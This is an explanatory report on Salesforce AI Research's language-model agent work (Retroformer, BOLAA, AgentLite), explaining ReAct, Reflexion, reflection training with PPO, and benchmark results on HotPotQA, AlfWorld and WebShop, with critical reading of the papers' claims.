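# Retroformer, BOLAA and AgentLite: Caiming Xiong's research on language-model agents

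## The researchers, the agents of 2023 and the tests they used

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until a task ends. The task might be to answer a question using Wikipedia or to buy a suitable nightstand from an online shop. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a team at Salesforce AI Research, part of the business-software company Salesforce, published three works on such agents. In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to write advice for a larger one after a failed attempt. In *BOLAA*, published the same month, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared existing agent designs and added their own, a coordinated team of specialised agents. *AgentLite* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a small open-source software library for building agents.

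Retroformer, BOLAA and AgentLite all address the problem of getting more out of an agent when the model inside it is either closed or weak. In 2023 the most capable models ran on the servers of companies such as OpenAI, which let outsiders send text in and read text back but did not share the models' parameters (the numbers that training sets). A model whose parameters stay fixed is called a frozen model. Anyone could download and retrain some other models, but these were mostly smaller and made much worse agents. Researchers could still change everything around the model, such as the text that goes into it, the notes the program keeps from earlier attempts, or the number of agents that share the job.

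Weiran Yao is the first author of Retroformer, and Zhiwei Liu is the first author of BOLAA and AgentLite. Caiming Xiong is second to last on all three author lists, among the positions that machine-learning papers usually reserve for senior researchers. He, Huan Wang and Silvio Savarese are corresponding authors of Retroformer and BOLAA. Those two papers have the same fifteen authors, in a different order. Seven of them are among AgentLite's thirteen authors, and only Liu gives a contact address in that paper. Author lists don't show who had which idea, so this report credits the results to the team.

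Xiong took his doctorate at the University at Buffalo and did postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to a biography from the conference organiser Kisaco Research. The biography lists him as vice-president of AI research and applied AI at Salesforce, while a Salesforce author page lists him as senior vice-president. He joined the start-up MetaMind in 2014, and Salesforce later bought it. Amplify Partners' *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence* says he spent a decade at Salesforce leading applied research.

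By May 2026 Xiong was one of eight co-founders of Recursive Superintelligence, a company led by Richard Socher, who had founded MetaMind and served as Salesforce's chief scientist. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) dates the company's public launch to 13 May and puts its valuation at $4.65 billion, with no product yet on the market. GV, one of its lead investors, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the company aims to build a system that can identify its own limitations and "actively rewrite its own codebase". Amplify's portrait of Xiong focuses on his product work and a 2018 paper on prompting. It leaves out the agent papers, so it doesn't connect his research on agents that learn from failure to the company's aim of building AI that improves itself.

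### The agent loop

Xiong also co-wrote a plain explanation of how a language model can take actions. He, Wang, Heinecke and Juan Carlos Niebles wrote it in September 2024 to announce xLAM, a family of Salesforce models built for agents. They start from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives observations and rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent is conventionally a model that chooses an action for each situation, but a general-purpose language model can take its place. With the right prompt, the language model will, with high probability, produce text in a fixed format that ordinary code called a parser can turn into a command. If the environment can also be described in words, its replies can go straight back into the prompt.

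*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) prints the trajectory of one such run, meaning the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations. The prompt described a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers and six shelves, and set the task of examining a mug with a desk lamp. The model first wrote a plan to find a mug and then a lamp. It issued commands to look in the drawers, and the environment returned a line of description after each one. When the model went to desk 1, the environment listed both a mug and a lamp there. The model took the mug, but its next command was to go to desk 1, where it already was, and the environment returned "Nothing happens." Desk 2 held another mug but no lamp. The model wrote that it had found a lamp there, tried twice to use it, and got the same reply both times, and the attempt ended in failure.

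Agents have since moved far beyond household tasks with lamps and mugs. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes most of the company's code. In November, *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) relayed a finding by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly through the company's own use of AI. The 2023 scores are out of date, but the comparisons between them are still of interest.

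### ReAct and its thoughts

The run with the mug used ReAct, a design on which all three Salesforce works build. It comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose first author is Shunyu Yao, a different person from the Weiran Yao of Retroformer. In their notation, an agent at step $t$ picks an action $a_t$ from a set of allowed actions $A$, given the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

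where each $o$ is an observation. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An output from $L$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. The program simply adds it to the context, so that later outputs can build on it. "Find a mug, then find a lamp" was a thought in this sense.

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on a Google model, PaLM-540B, without training it further. They put a few worked examples in its prompt, in which people had typed out their reasoning alongside their actions. In question answering, the model produced a thought before every action, while in long household tasks its own output determined when a thought appeared.

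When the researchers read through 50 wrong answers from ReAct, they attributed nearly half to faulty reasoning, including a frequent pattern in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23%. ReAct has no way to correct either problem between attempts, because each new attempt starts from the same prompt. Shinn and colleagues reran ReAct on questions it had failed, with some randomness in the model's output, and it still answered none of them correctly.

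### Reflexion and its need for a signal

Reflexion adds two parts to a ReAct agent. An evaluator scores the finished trajectory, and a frozen language model then receives the trajectory and the score and writes a reflection, a short text on what went wrong and what to try next. The program puts the reflection into the prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping only the last one to three reflections. The cycle repeats until an attempt passes the evaluator or the agent reaches the limit on attempts.

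According to the reflection written after the failed run with the mug, the agent had searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second. The reflection also included the lamp's location, desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent succeeded in three commands, going to desk 1, taking the mug and using the lamp. It still picked up the mug first, so the diagnosis about order seems to have been irrelevant. The lamp's location was the part that helped. A reflection can evidently be useful without correctly explaining the failure, which makes it hard to judge one by reading it.

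This process requires a signal that the attempt failed, and Shinn and colleagues obtained it differently for each kind of task. In question answering, they compared the agent's answer with the known correct one, which is possible on a benchmark but not when someone asks a question because they don't know the answer. For household tasks, they used a rule of thumb under which the agent reflected if it had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. They also tried using a language model as the judge for these tasks. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran them.

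An experiment on 50 hard programming problems in Rust shows how much the signal matters. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, and adding tests without reflections left the score unchanged. With both tests and reflections it solved 68%. With reflections but no tests it solved only 52%, because without a signal the model kept editing programs that were already correct. The sample is small, and the gain amounts to only four problems, but the drop has a clear explanation.

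The quality of a reflection also depends on the model that writes it. Starchat-beta, a much weaker open model, scored 26% on programming both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges only in stronger, larger models. This is a problem for anyone who can only modify a small model, and Retroformer's training was meant to solve it.

### AlfWorld, HotPotQA and WebShop

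The Salesforce team tested Retroformer in three environments and used two of them, HotPotQA and WebShop, again for BOLAA and AgentLite.

AlfWorld is the household game with the mug and the lamp. It has six types of task, such as finding an object, moving it, or cooling it in the fridge. A single game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Researchers usually report the success rate, which is the share of 134 games that the agent completes in full. ReAct reached 71% with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. Without the thoughts, the same prompts reached 45% at best. BUTLER, an older system that learned from 100,000 expert trajectories per task type, reached 37%. With Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues completed 130 of the 134 games, but they used a different model and counted successes across a dozen rounds of attempts, so their result is not directly comparable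 with ReAct's 71%.

Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts explain ReAct's performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on AlfWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupt it. The original set-up is consistent with this explanation, since each game came with two worked examples of the same type of task. But similarity cannot fully explain the original result, because the prompts without thoughts used the same examples and did much worse. The two findings would both make sense if thoughts help mainly when the examples already show the model nearly what to do. In that case, a good AlfWorld score is weak evidence of a general ability to plan.

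HotPotQA is a set of 113,000 questions, each of which requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues built a version in which the agent can search for a page by title, look up the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, or finish with an answer. A search returns the first five sentences of the page, or five similar titles if there is no such page. Yao's team made the search tool weak on purpose so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page.

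The strict way to score an answer is exact match, under which the success rate is the share of answers identical to the reference. A more lenient measure is the F1 score, which gives credit for shared words. Let precision $P$ be the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the right answer, and recall $R$ the share of words in the right answer that the agent's answer contains. Then

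$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Weiran Yao and colleagues discuss a question whose right answer is the television series "Teen Titans Go". Suppose an agent replies "Teen Titans", which is a different series. Both of its words occur in the right answer, so $P = 1$. It includes two of the three required words, so $R = 2/3$ and $F_1 = 0.8$. Exact match gives zero. F1 is useful as a training signal because it separates a near miss from nonsense, but the average can be high even when many answers are wrong. The Retroformer team used F1 as a reward in training. Liu and colleagues used it as the main HotPotQA score in BOLAA and reported it next to accuracy in AgentLite.

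ReAct answered 27.4% of HotPotQA questions correctly by exact match, slightly below the 29.4% the same model scored by reasoning step by step without access to Wikipedia. Letting the agent fall back on its own reasoning when the search failed raised the score to 35.1%, while systems trained specially for the task scored 67.5%. Reflexion raised the score of a ReAct agent running on GPT-4 from 39% to 51% on a sample of 100 questions by letting it retry, with a signal after each try showing whether the answer was right.

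WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a shopper's request and can search or click. One request in the BOLAA paper asks for a camera tripod that has a quick release, is easy to carry and costs less than $130, which the researchers count as three required attributes. The reward is the share of the desired attributes that the purchased product has. The success rate counts only purchases that meet every requirement, so a tripod that lacked only the quick release would earn two thirds of the full reward but count as a failure.

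An agent's average reward can be much higher than its success rate. ReAct's average reward was 66.6 out of 100, but it found a fully suitable product in only 40% of tasks. Even human experts, who averaged 82.1, did so in 59.6%.

Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop, but stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections did not help. They suspected the search engine was the cause. In AlfWorld, the agent's observations show which actions are permitted, whereas a shop's search box accepts anything and handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent has to try very different queries to succeed. The frozen model's reflections did not lead it to such queries.

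## Retroformer: an experiment in training a model to explain failures

In Reflexion, a frozen model writes the reflections, so the agent can learn from a failure only what that model can already work out. Retroformer, which Weiran Yao and colleagues presented at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, instead trains a separate model to write them. A large frozen model, the actor, attempts the task with a ReAct prompt. If it fails, the trained model, a much smaller one called the retrospective model, reads the record of the attempt and writes a reflection that goes into the actor's next prompt.

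### The actor as part of the environment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $T(s,a)$. The Salesforce team counted the actor as part of the environment. The retrospective model produces a prompt $x$, the frozen actor $L$ turns it into an action $L(x)$, and the shop or the household game responds. Together they behave like a single environment with the rule

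$$T'(s,x) = T(s, L(x)).$$

Training against $T'$ requires only the input text and the resulting reward, so the actor's parameters can stay on OpenAI's servers and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. It also involves fewer decisions. An AlfWorld game can take dozens of moves, but the retrospective model makes only one choice per failure, which is what to write in its reflection. The entire next attempt is treated as the result of that choice.

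The team rated each reflection by how much better the actor did with it. If $G_i$ is the return of attempt $i$, meaning the total reward the environment gave for it, then a reflection $y$ written after that attempt in response to the prompt $x$ has the rating

$$r(x,y) = G_{i+1} - G_i.$$

Yao and colleagues set the actor's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that changes in the return would come mostly from the reflection. Each reflection is rated only on the next attempt, so one that helps on the third try but not the second gets no credit.

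For example, one HotPotQA question asked for the Teen Titans spin-off series featuring the voice of the actress who played Juliet Starling in the video game *Lollipop Chainsaw*. The agent identified the actress as Tara Strong but answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!" instead of just "Teen Titans Go!". The researchers drop common words such as "and" before computing F1, which leaves five words in the agent's answer. Three of them match the reference, so precision is 3/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. A reflection that leads to the right answer raises the return from 0.75 to 1, so its rating is +0.25. If the agent repeats its mistake, the rating is 0.

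The untrained model's reflection on this failure recommended searching for *Lollipop Chainsaw* and then looking up the actress, which the agent had already done. It then moved on to an unrelated question about a novel. The trained model's reflection was cleaner and directed the actor to Tara Strong and the two series. Yao and colleagues present it as a sign of better "root cause analysis", but its diagnosis is wrong. According to the reflection, the agent had failed to find the series, but the agent had found the series and named one too many. In another example, the trained model clearly separated its diagnosis from its new plan, but the plan replaced the query "James Henry Miller's wife" with the vaguer "Miller's wife". The rating doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true, so training favours whatever text makes the next attempt go better.

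### Collecting reflections and training on them

To gather data, the team ran the actor on a set of training tasks. After each failure, the untrained retrospective model wrote two different reflections, and the actor tried again with each. The team labeled the reflection with the higher rating "accepted" and the other "rejected". Both retries follow the same failed attempt, so $G_i$ cancels out and the comparison depends only on which retry went better. In AlfWorld, where the reward is either 1 or 0, a pair is informative only if one retry succeeds and the other fails.

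The team collected 3,383 reflections for HotPotQA, 523 for AlfWorld and 267 for WebShop. Of the HotPotQA reflections, 1,084 had a positive rating, so about a third were followed by a better answer even before training.

The retrospective model was LongChat, an open model with seven billion parameters that can read long inputs. The researchers kept its original parameters fixed and trained small add-ons called LoRA adapters (from "low-rank adaptation"). An adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large matrix of parameters, and training changes only the narrow ones. The smaller version of Retroformer has 0.53 million trainable parameters, less than 0.01 per cent of the model, and the larger has 2.25 million.

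Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which LongChat learned to imitate the positively rated reflections. The team then trained a separate reward model on the accepted and rejected pairs, to predict how good a reflection is without running the actor again. In the last stage, LongChat wrote new reflections, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the adapters. PPO is a policy gradient method, meaning that it makes better-rewarded outputs more likely, and it keeps each update small. The quantity to maximise was the average of

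$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy. The second term averages to a measure of difference called the KL divergence. It penalises LongChat for drifting far from the reference, which makes it harder to earn a high score with odd text that happens to fool the reward model.

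The reward model is also used after training, for best-of-$n$ selection. When the agent fails a test task, LongChat writes several candidate reflections, and only the one the reward model scores highest goes into the actor's prompt.

Companies use much the same sequence of steps to train chatbots on human preferences, but Retroformer uses the environment's return instead of human judges. Yao and colleagues object that most agents are not "optimized or aligned with environment reward functions", and by "aligned" they mean fitted to the score of a particular environment. In AI safety, the word usually refers to human values or intentions, which none of the Retroformer experiments measures.

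### The scores

The team tested the agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, 134 AlfWorld games and 100 WebShop requests. The table gives success rates for the larger version of Retroformer, with GPT-3 (the text-davinci-003 model) and GPT-4 as actors. Reflexion and Retroformer had up to four retries, and ReAct had none.

| Actor | Method | HotPotQA | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | ReAct | 34% | 62.69% | 33% |
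| GPT-3 | Reflexion | 50% | 84.33% | 35% |
| GPT-3 | Retroformer | 54% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | ReAct | 40% | 77.61% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | Reflexion | 52% | 85.07% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | Retroformer | 54% | 100% | 46% |

In the paper's introduction, Yao and colleagues report improvements of 18% on HotPotQA, 36% on AlfWorld and 4% on WebShop. These figures are close to Retroformer's leads over ReAct with GPT-3, which are 20, 37 and 3 percentage points. But ReAct had one attempt at each task, while Retroformer had up to five. Reflexion is the fairer comparison, and Retroformer leads it by 4, 16 and 1 points with GPT-3, and by 2, 15 and 2 with GPT-4.

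Retroformer's four-point lead on HotPotQA is a difference of four questions. In the most favourable case, Retroformer answered every question that Reflexion did and four more. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, all four would go to Retroformer one time in 16. Its lead on WebShop with GPT-3 is a single purchase. Only the AlfWorld result is clearly beyond chance. Retroformer completed all 134 games and Reflexion completed 113. If the two methods were equally good, all 21 games that separate them would go to Retroformer about once in two million times.

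Retroformer's lead is larger after a single retry. With GPT-3, it reached 48% on HotPotQA, compared with 42% for Reflexion, and 97.76% on AlfWorld, compared with 76.87%. Yao and colleagues call their agents "faster learners", which fairly describes the AlfWorld result. But on WebShop, the larger version scored 34% after one retry, one percentage point below Reflexion.

The team also trained a LongChat agent to perform the tasks itself, using soft actor-critic, an established algorithm. It reached 27% on HotPotQA, 59.7% on AlfWorld and 30% on WebShop, below the untrained GPT-3 agent on all three. The small model had about the same number of trainable parameters in both roles, and was evidently more useful as an adviser than as an actor.

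Like Reflexion, Retroformer helped little in WebShop. Yao and colleagues concede that verbal feedback is probably "not an optimal method for this environment". They add that their fine-tuning "still proves effective" there, but that claim rests on a difference of only one or two purchases. Later work with a different method also found reflection less useful in WebShop. *R$^3$L* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reflect and retry, and retries beat the first attempt 73.9% of the time in AlfWorld but only 36.5% of the time in WebShop.

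### What produced the gain

Yao and colleagues credit the improvement to their policy gradient training. However, Retroformer differs from the Reflexion baseline in several ways. On HotPotQA, the Reflexion agent's reflections came from GPT-3, while Retroformer's came from LongChat. LongChat also had supervised fine-tuning, then PPO, and then best-of-$n$ selection. The results include no agent that used an untrained LongChat to write reflections, none with supervised fine-tuning alone and none without best-of-$n$. They show that the full method beats Reflexion on AlfWorld, but not how much of the gain is due to PPO. If an untrained LongChat writes much worse reflections than GPT-3, then training achieved more than the table suggests.

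In *SAMULE* (2025), Ge, Romeo and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division retrained Retroformer's retrospective model on HotPotQA, starting from a newer and smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 3B. One version followed the original recipe and solved 43% of the questions. The other solved 44% after they replaced the reward model and PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the retrospective model directly on pairs of accepted and rejected outputs. PPO therefore seems unnecessary. Both versions began with supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preference stage improves on fine-tuning alone.

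The same researchers then ran the DPO version on harder planning tasks, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the actor, and its trained reflections usually worked better than Reflexion's untrained ones. On TravelPlanner, where the agent must plan a trip within a budget and other constraints, the DPO version passed 12.78% of the tasks, compared with 5.56% for Reflexion. On another benchmark, NATURAL PLAN, it did better than Reflexion at scheduling meetings (44% to 40.5%) but worse at planning trips (47.5% to 50%).

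Ge and colleagues did better than both with a method that uses no reinforcement learning. They had a large model compare failed plans with a valid one, sort the errors into types and draw lessons across tasks, and then trained the small model to imitate the resulting reflections. The method reached 20% on TravelPlanner and still reached 18.33% when they withheld the valid plans, so access to the answers was not the main advantage. They conclude that the quality of the reflections in the training data matters more than how sophisticated the algorithm is. That fits how Retroformer works, since an untrained LongChat wrote all of its original examples, and a model learns little from choosing the better of two reflections if neither identifies the problem.

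One of their examples illustrates this well, though they picked it themselves. An agent had planned a trip that cost $2,064 on a budget of $1,900, and had booked one night in a flat with a two-night minimum. The printed part of the Retroformer variant's reflection listed problems with geography and meal times that weren't in the plan, and gave some general budgeting advice. The *SAMULE* reflection identified both real errors.

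### Transfer, and the need to know that an attempt failed

According to the abstract, Retroformer learns from rewards "across multiple environments and tasks". The test tasks were new, but they came from the same three environments as the training data. Yao and colleagues did not test whether a retrospective model trained on household games could write useful reflections about shopping. The retrospective model may transfer to some extent between actors, because the training details mention only GPT-3 and the gains with GPT-4 are similar, but they don't claim this.

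Later researchers have addressed transfer directly. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the reflection consists of new standing instructions for future tasks. During training, the reward for each candidate set of instructions is the average reward the actor gets when it replays the previous batch of tasks with them. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small adviser to guide a cheap model. The adviser can then guide a more powerful closed model without further tuning.

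Like Reflexion, Retroformer needs a signal of whether the agent has failed, which in HotPotQA again comes from the answer key. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), which also trains models to write reflections, cites evidence that models cannot reliably find their own errors without access to the right answer, and that repeated reflection brings diminishing returns. The 54% on HotPotQA is therefore the score of an agent that is told up to four times that it is wrong.

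### Advice for closed models and its alternatives

Retroformer argues for training a small retrospective model largely because OpenAI offered no way to fine-tune its models by reinforcement learning. The small model can plug into any closed model, and the paper suggests training other parts of an agent in the same way, such as the module that summarises its memory. This saves on training hardware, but each rating still requires a complete new attempt by the closed model, which for HotPotQA alone meant thousands of paid runs.

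Some later methods also train the actor, which Retroformer keeps frozen. RetroAct, introduced by Feng, Lan and colleagues in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (2025), trains acting and reflecting together, so that the actor can improve as well as the advice it receives. This requires a model whose parameters can be changed.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and uses an untrained reflector to train the actor. After an attempt, the reflector comments on each step separately. The algorithm then measures how far each comment shifts the actor's probabilities, from $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ to $\pi'(a \mid s)$, and treats

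$$\beta \log \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

as an estimate of how much better action $a$ is than the actor's usual behaviour in state $s$. Training moves the actor in that direction. In four grid-world tasks, this method ended above Reflexion, whose gains soon levelled off. The authors put part of the difference down to how specific the comments were. Reflexion produced advice about looking for chances to move closer to the goal, while the step-by-step reflector recommended picking up the green key before heading for the grey box. In one of the tasks, training still worked when the researchers deliberately made 30% of the feedback wrong.

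*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, trains no parameters. It runs a system on a few tasks, then has a language model reflect on the records and rewrite the system's prompts. It keeps a rewrite if the score improves. It also keeps a varied pool of prompts that each do best on some task, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. Across six tasks, including HotPotQA, GEPA beat GRPO, a newer policy gradient method, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. This doesn't test Retroformer directly, because GRPO trained the system that did the task rather than a model that writes reflections, but it weakens the argument that learning from failure needs gradients. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a written record contains far more information than a single number, and Retroformer's training signal is a single number.

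Later papers also train a small adviser, but change when it gives advice. The adviser in *How to Train Your Advisor* writes its guidance before the large model answers, so it needs a reward during training but doesn't need each attempt to be judged once it is in use. *AdviSD* (2026) extends this approach to long tasks, where the adviser can comment as the work proceeds or stay silent. In one recorded run, the adviser commented on six of the large model's 13 responses.

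## BOLAA: a benchmark comparison of single agents and a coordinated team

BOLAA divides actions among several agents, whereas in Retroformer a small model generates advice for a single actor that makes every move. In WebShop, one BOLAA agent only writes search queries, another only picks buttons, and a controller selects which acts next. Liu and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop on language-model agents. They argue that a single agent struggles with complex tasks because its model can read only so much text at once and generalises imperfectly. To test this, they compared BOLAA with five single-agent designs.

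### The six designs

The simplest design is the zero-shot agent. Its prompt describes the permitted actions but contains no worked examples, and the program adds the earlier actions and observations at every step. A variant, zero-shot with thinking, has the model write a thought before it acts. ReAct adds worked examples to this variant, which take up some of the limited space in the prompt.

PlanAct also uses examples, but the model writes one plan before it has seen the environment, instead of a thought at each step. PlanReAct combines the plan with the thoughts. Liu and colleagues expected the thoughts to limit the damage from a wrong plan.

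BOLAA's specialists, which Liu and colleagues call labor agents, interact with the environment only through the controller. Suppose a shopper wants a camera tripod with a quick release for under $130. The controller selects the search agent and sends it a message about the task. The search agent replies with a query, perhaps "travel tripod quick release", which the controller turns into a command and submits to the shop. The shop returns a page of products and clickable buttons. The controller then selects the click agent, which names the button to open a product and, later, the button to buy it.

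Liu and colleagues don't state the rule the controller uses to select an agent. They leave a controller that uses a language model to future work, so ordinary code presumably made the choice. In their released code, the team is called "Search_Click_Control_Webrun_Agent", which suggests that they built this controller specifically for the shop. A simple rule could work well there, such as calling the search agent whenever the page has a search box.

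### Scores in the shop

Liu and colleagues ran all six designs with 15 language models, three from OpenAI and 12 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested each combination on 900 shopping requests, 150 at each of six levels of complexity, defined by the number of attributes the product had to have. The scores are average rewards, and the researchers don't report how often an agent found a fully suitable product.

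The table compares BOLAA with whichever single design did best for each model. The number before the "b" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Best single design | Its reward | BOLAA's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastchat-t5-3b | Zero-shot | 0.397 | 0.517 |
| vicuna-7b | ReAct | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| vicuna-13b | PlanReAct | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| vicuna-33b | PlanAct | 0.369 | 0.561 |
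| llama-2-7b | PlanAct | 0.316 | 0.465 |
| llama-2-13b | PlanAct | 0.489 | 0.372 |
| llama-2-70b | ReAct | 0.443 | 0.504 |
| mpt-7b | PlanReAct | 0.157 | 0.063 |
| mpt-30b | PlanReAct | 0.320 | 0.438 |
| xgen-7b | PlanAct | 0.157 | 0.370 |
| longchat-7b | PlanReAct | 0.132 | 0.196 |
| longchat-13b | PlanReAct | 0.402 | 0.321 |
| text-davinci-003 | ReAct | 0.547 | 0.634 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | PlanReAct | 0.548 | 0.657 |
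| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | Zero-shot | 0.566 | 0.654 |

BOLAA raised the average reward from 0.548 to 0.657 with gpt-3.5-turbo, and by almost 0.09 with each of the other two OpenAI models. Each score is an average over 900 tasks, so a gap of more than 0.05 is unlikely to be due to chance.

In WebShop, BOLAA came first with 11 of the 15 models and lost to a single agent with vicuna-7b, llama-2-13b, mpt-7b and longchat-13b, although Liu and colleagues write that it "consistently yields the best performance" there. With llama-2-13b it lost by 0.12 in reward, slightly more than its winning margin with gpt-3.5-turbo. The four models all have 7 or 13 billion parameters, but BOLAA won with four other models of those sizes, so size alone doesn't explain the losses. Across all 15 models, BOLAA's reward was on average 0.07 higher than that of the best single design, which is a demanding comparison because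 nobody choosing a single design in advance would know which of the five was best.

In BOLAA, fastchat-t5-3b, a model with three billion parameters, scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama did in any single-agent design and came close to text-davinci-003 working alone. Liu and colleagues infer that several small agents are the better choice when computing power is scarce. But this small model was unusual. It scored 0.397 even as a zero-shot agent, while no other open model scored above 0.17 that way. Vicuna-7b and mpt-7b, which are more than twice its size, scored only about 0.06 in BOLAA, and most of the small models did not come close to the OpenAI agents. The researchers also see potential in fine-tuning several small specialists instead of one large generalist, but they did not try it.

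### Searching and clicking

Liu and colleagues also measured recall, the share of tasks in which the agent's searches turned up the target product. As a zero-shot agent, llama-2-70b found the target product in a third of the tasks (a recall of 0.334) but bought almost nothing suitable (a reward of 0.012). The researchers conclude that writing a query and choosing the correct click require different abilities, and that choosing the click is harder.

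The same model's results with ReAct complicate this explanation. Its recall was only slightly higher, at 0.379, but its reward was much higher, at 0.443. The worked examples helped almost entirely with what the agent did after searching. The zero-shot agent may have been able to judge products well enough but not known how to complete a purchase in this shop.

BOLAA's gains also came mostly after the search. With vicuna-33b, recall was 0.382 for ReAct and 0.396 for BOLAA, while the reward rose from 0.189 to 0.561. With gpt-3.5-turbo, recall was the same to three decimal places, but the reward was 0.538 for ReAct and 0.657 for BOLAA. These figures suggest that better clicking contributed more than the more accurate searches that Liu and colleagues credit to the separate search agent. With BOLAA, Llama-2-13b had the highest recall in the experiment (0.408), but its reward was lower than with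 PlanAct, where its recall was 0.328.

The researchers broke the scores down by task complexity for text-davinci-003 and llama-2-70b. BOLAA led at all six levels with both models. Rewards fell as the number of required attributes grew, but stopped falling after four. Recall rose with complexity, because a longer request gives the agent more to put in its query.

### When a plan helps

Planning helped most of the open models in WebShop but hurt most models on HotPotQA. In WebShop, PlanAct beat ReAct for nine of the 12 open models, though for none of the OpenAI models. Liu and colleagues also ran the five single-agent designs on 300 HotPotQA questions, 100 each from the easy, medium and hard levels. PlanAct did worse than ReAct for 12 of the 15 models, and ReAct was the best design for 11. With llama-2-70b, the average F1 score was 0.356 for ReAct and 0.142 for PlanAct.

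The researchers attribute this to the agent planning before it searches, when it doesn't yet have the information these questions require. The model invents the missing details, and the resulting plan misleads it. This explanation makes sense for a question such as the one about the Teen Titans series, where the agent has to identify the actress before it can look for her other roles. A shopping request, by contrast, lists most of what the agent needs to know, so planning early is less risky.

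Liu and colleagues also report that the OpenAI models did best with the two zero-shot designs, but among the single-agent designs in WebShop, this was true only of gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. Text-davinci-003 did best with ReAct and gpt-3.5-turbo with PlanReAct. A weaker version of the claim holds, since the plain zero-shot agent came within 0.05 of the best single-agent design for all three models. On HotPotQA, both versions of gpt-3.5-turbo did best as zero-shot agents, but text-davinci-003 scored 0.450 with ReAct and 0.343 without thoughts or examples.

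Longchat-13b can read four times as much text at once as llama-2-13b, yet it received lower rewards in WebShop with every agent design. The researchers found in the logs that agents made up more information as their runs grew longer, which offset some of the benefit of the longer context.

Liu and colleagues report no HotPotQA results for BOLAA because they found that the actions in that task depend too closely on the same reasoning to be split between agents. All the evidence for BOLAA therefore comes from one simulated shop, where the two actions are easy to assign to separate agents.

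### Possible causes of the gain

BOLAA differs from the single agents in several ways. Each labor agent's prompt covers one type of action, so it can be shorter and more specific. The controller also restricts what the model can do at each step, so it can't try to search when it ought to click. A single agent could have both advantages if its program changed the prompt and the permitted actions from page to page. Such an agent would be hard to distinguish from BOLAA, because BOLAA's two labor agents run on the same language model and take turns. The experiment did not include one, so it can't show whether having two agents matters. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the labor agents had worked examples or wrote thoughts, only that such agents could think and plan.

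The paper also doesn't report what each design cost to run. BOLAA may well have been cheap. If its controller is ordinary code, each action takes one call to a language model, the same as for a zero-shot agent. Teams whose members discuss the task or report to a language-model manager need many more calls.

### Later comparisons of teams and single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, prompts and maximum number of steps the same. The agents worked separately in one kind of team and debated in another. In the third, an orchestrator handed out subtasks, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion among the agents. They tested 260 combinations of agent setup, model and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

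The teams did far better on financial analysis, where the single agent averaged 34.9% and the team with an orchestrator 63.1%. One agent could study the news while others went through company filings and assessed operations. In PlanCraft, a test of crafting in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, averaging between 17.0% and 34.6% against the single agent's 56.8%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, although every agent could already see it, and only the third did any crafting. Over all six benchmarks, teams were on average 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to perform equally well.

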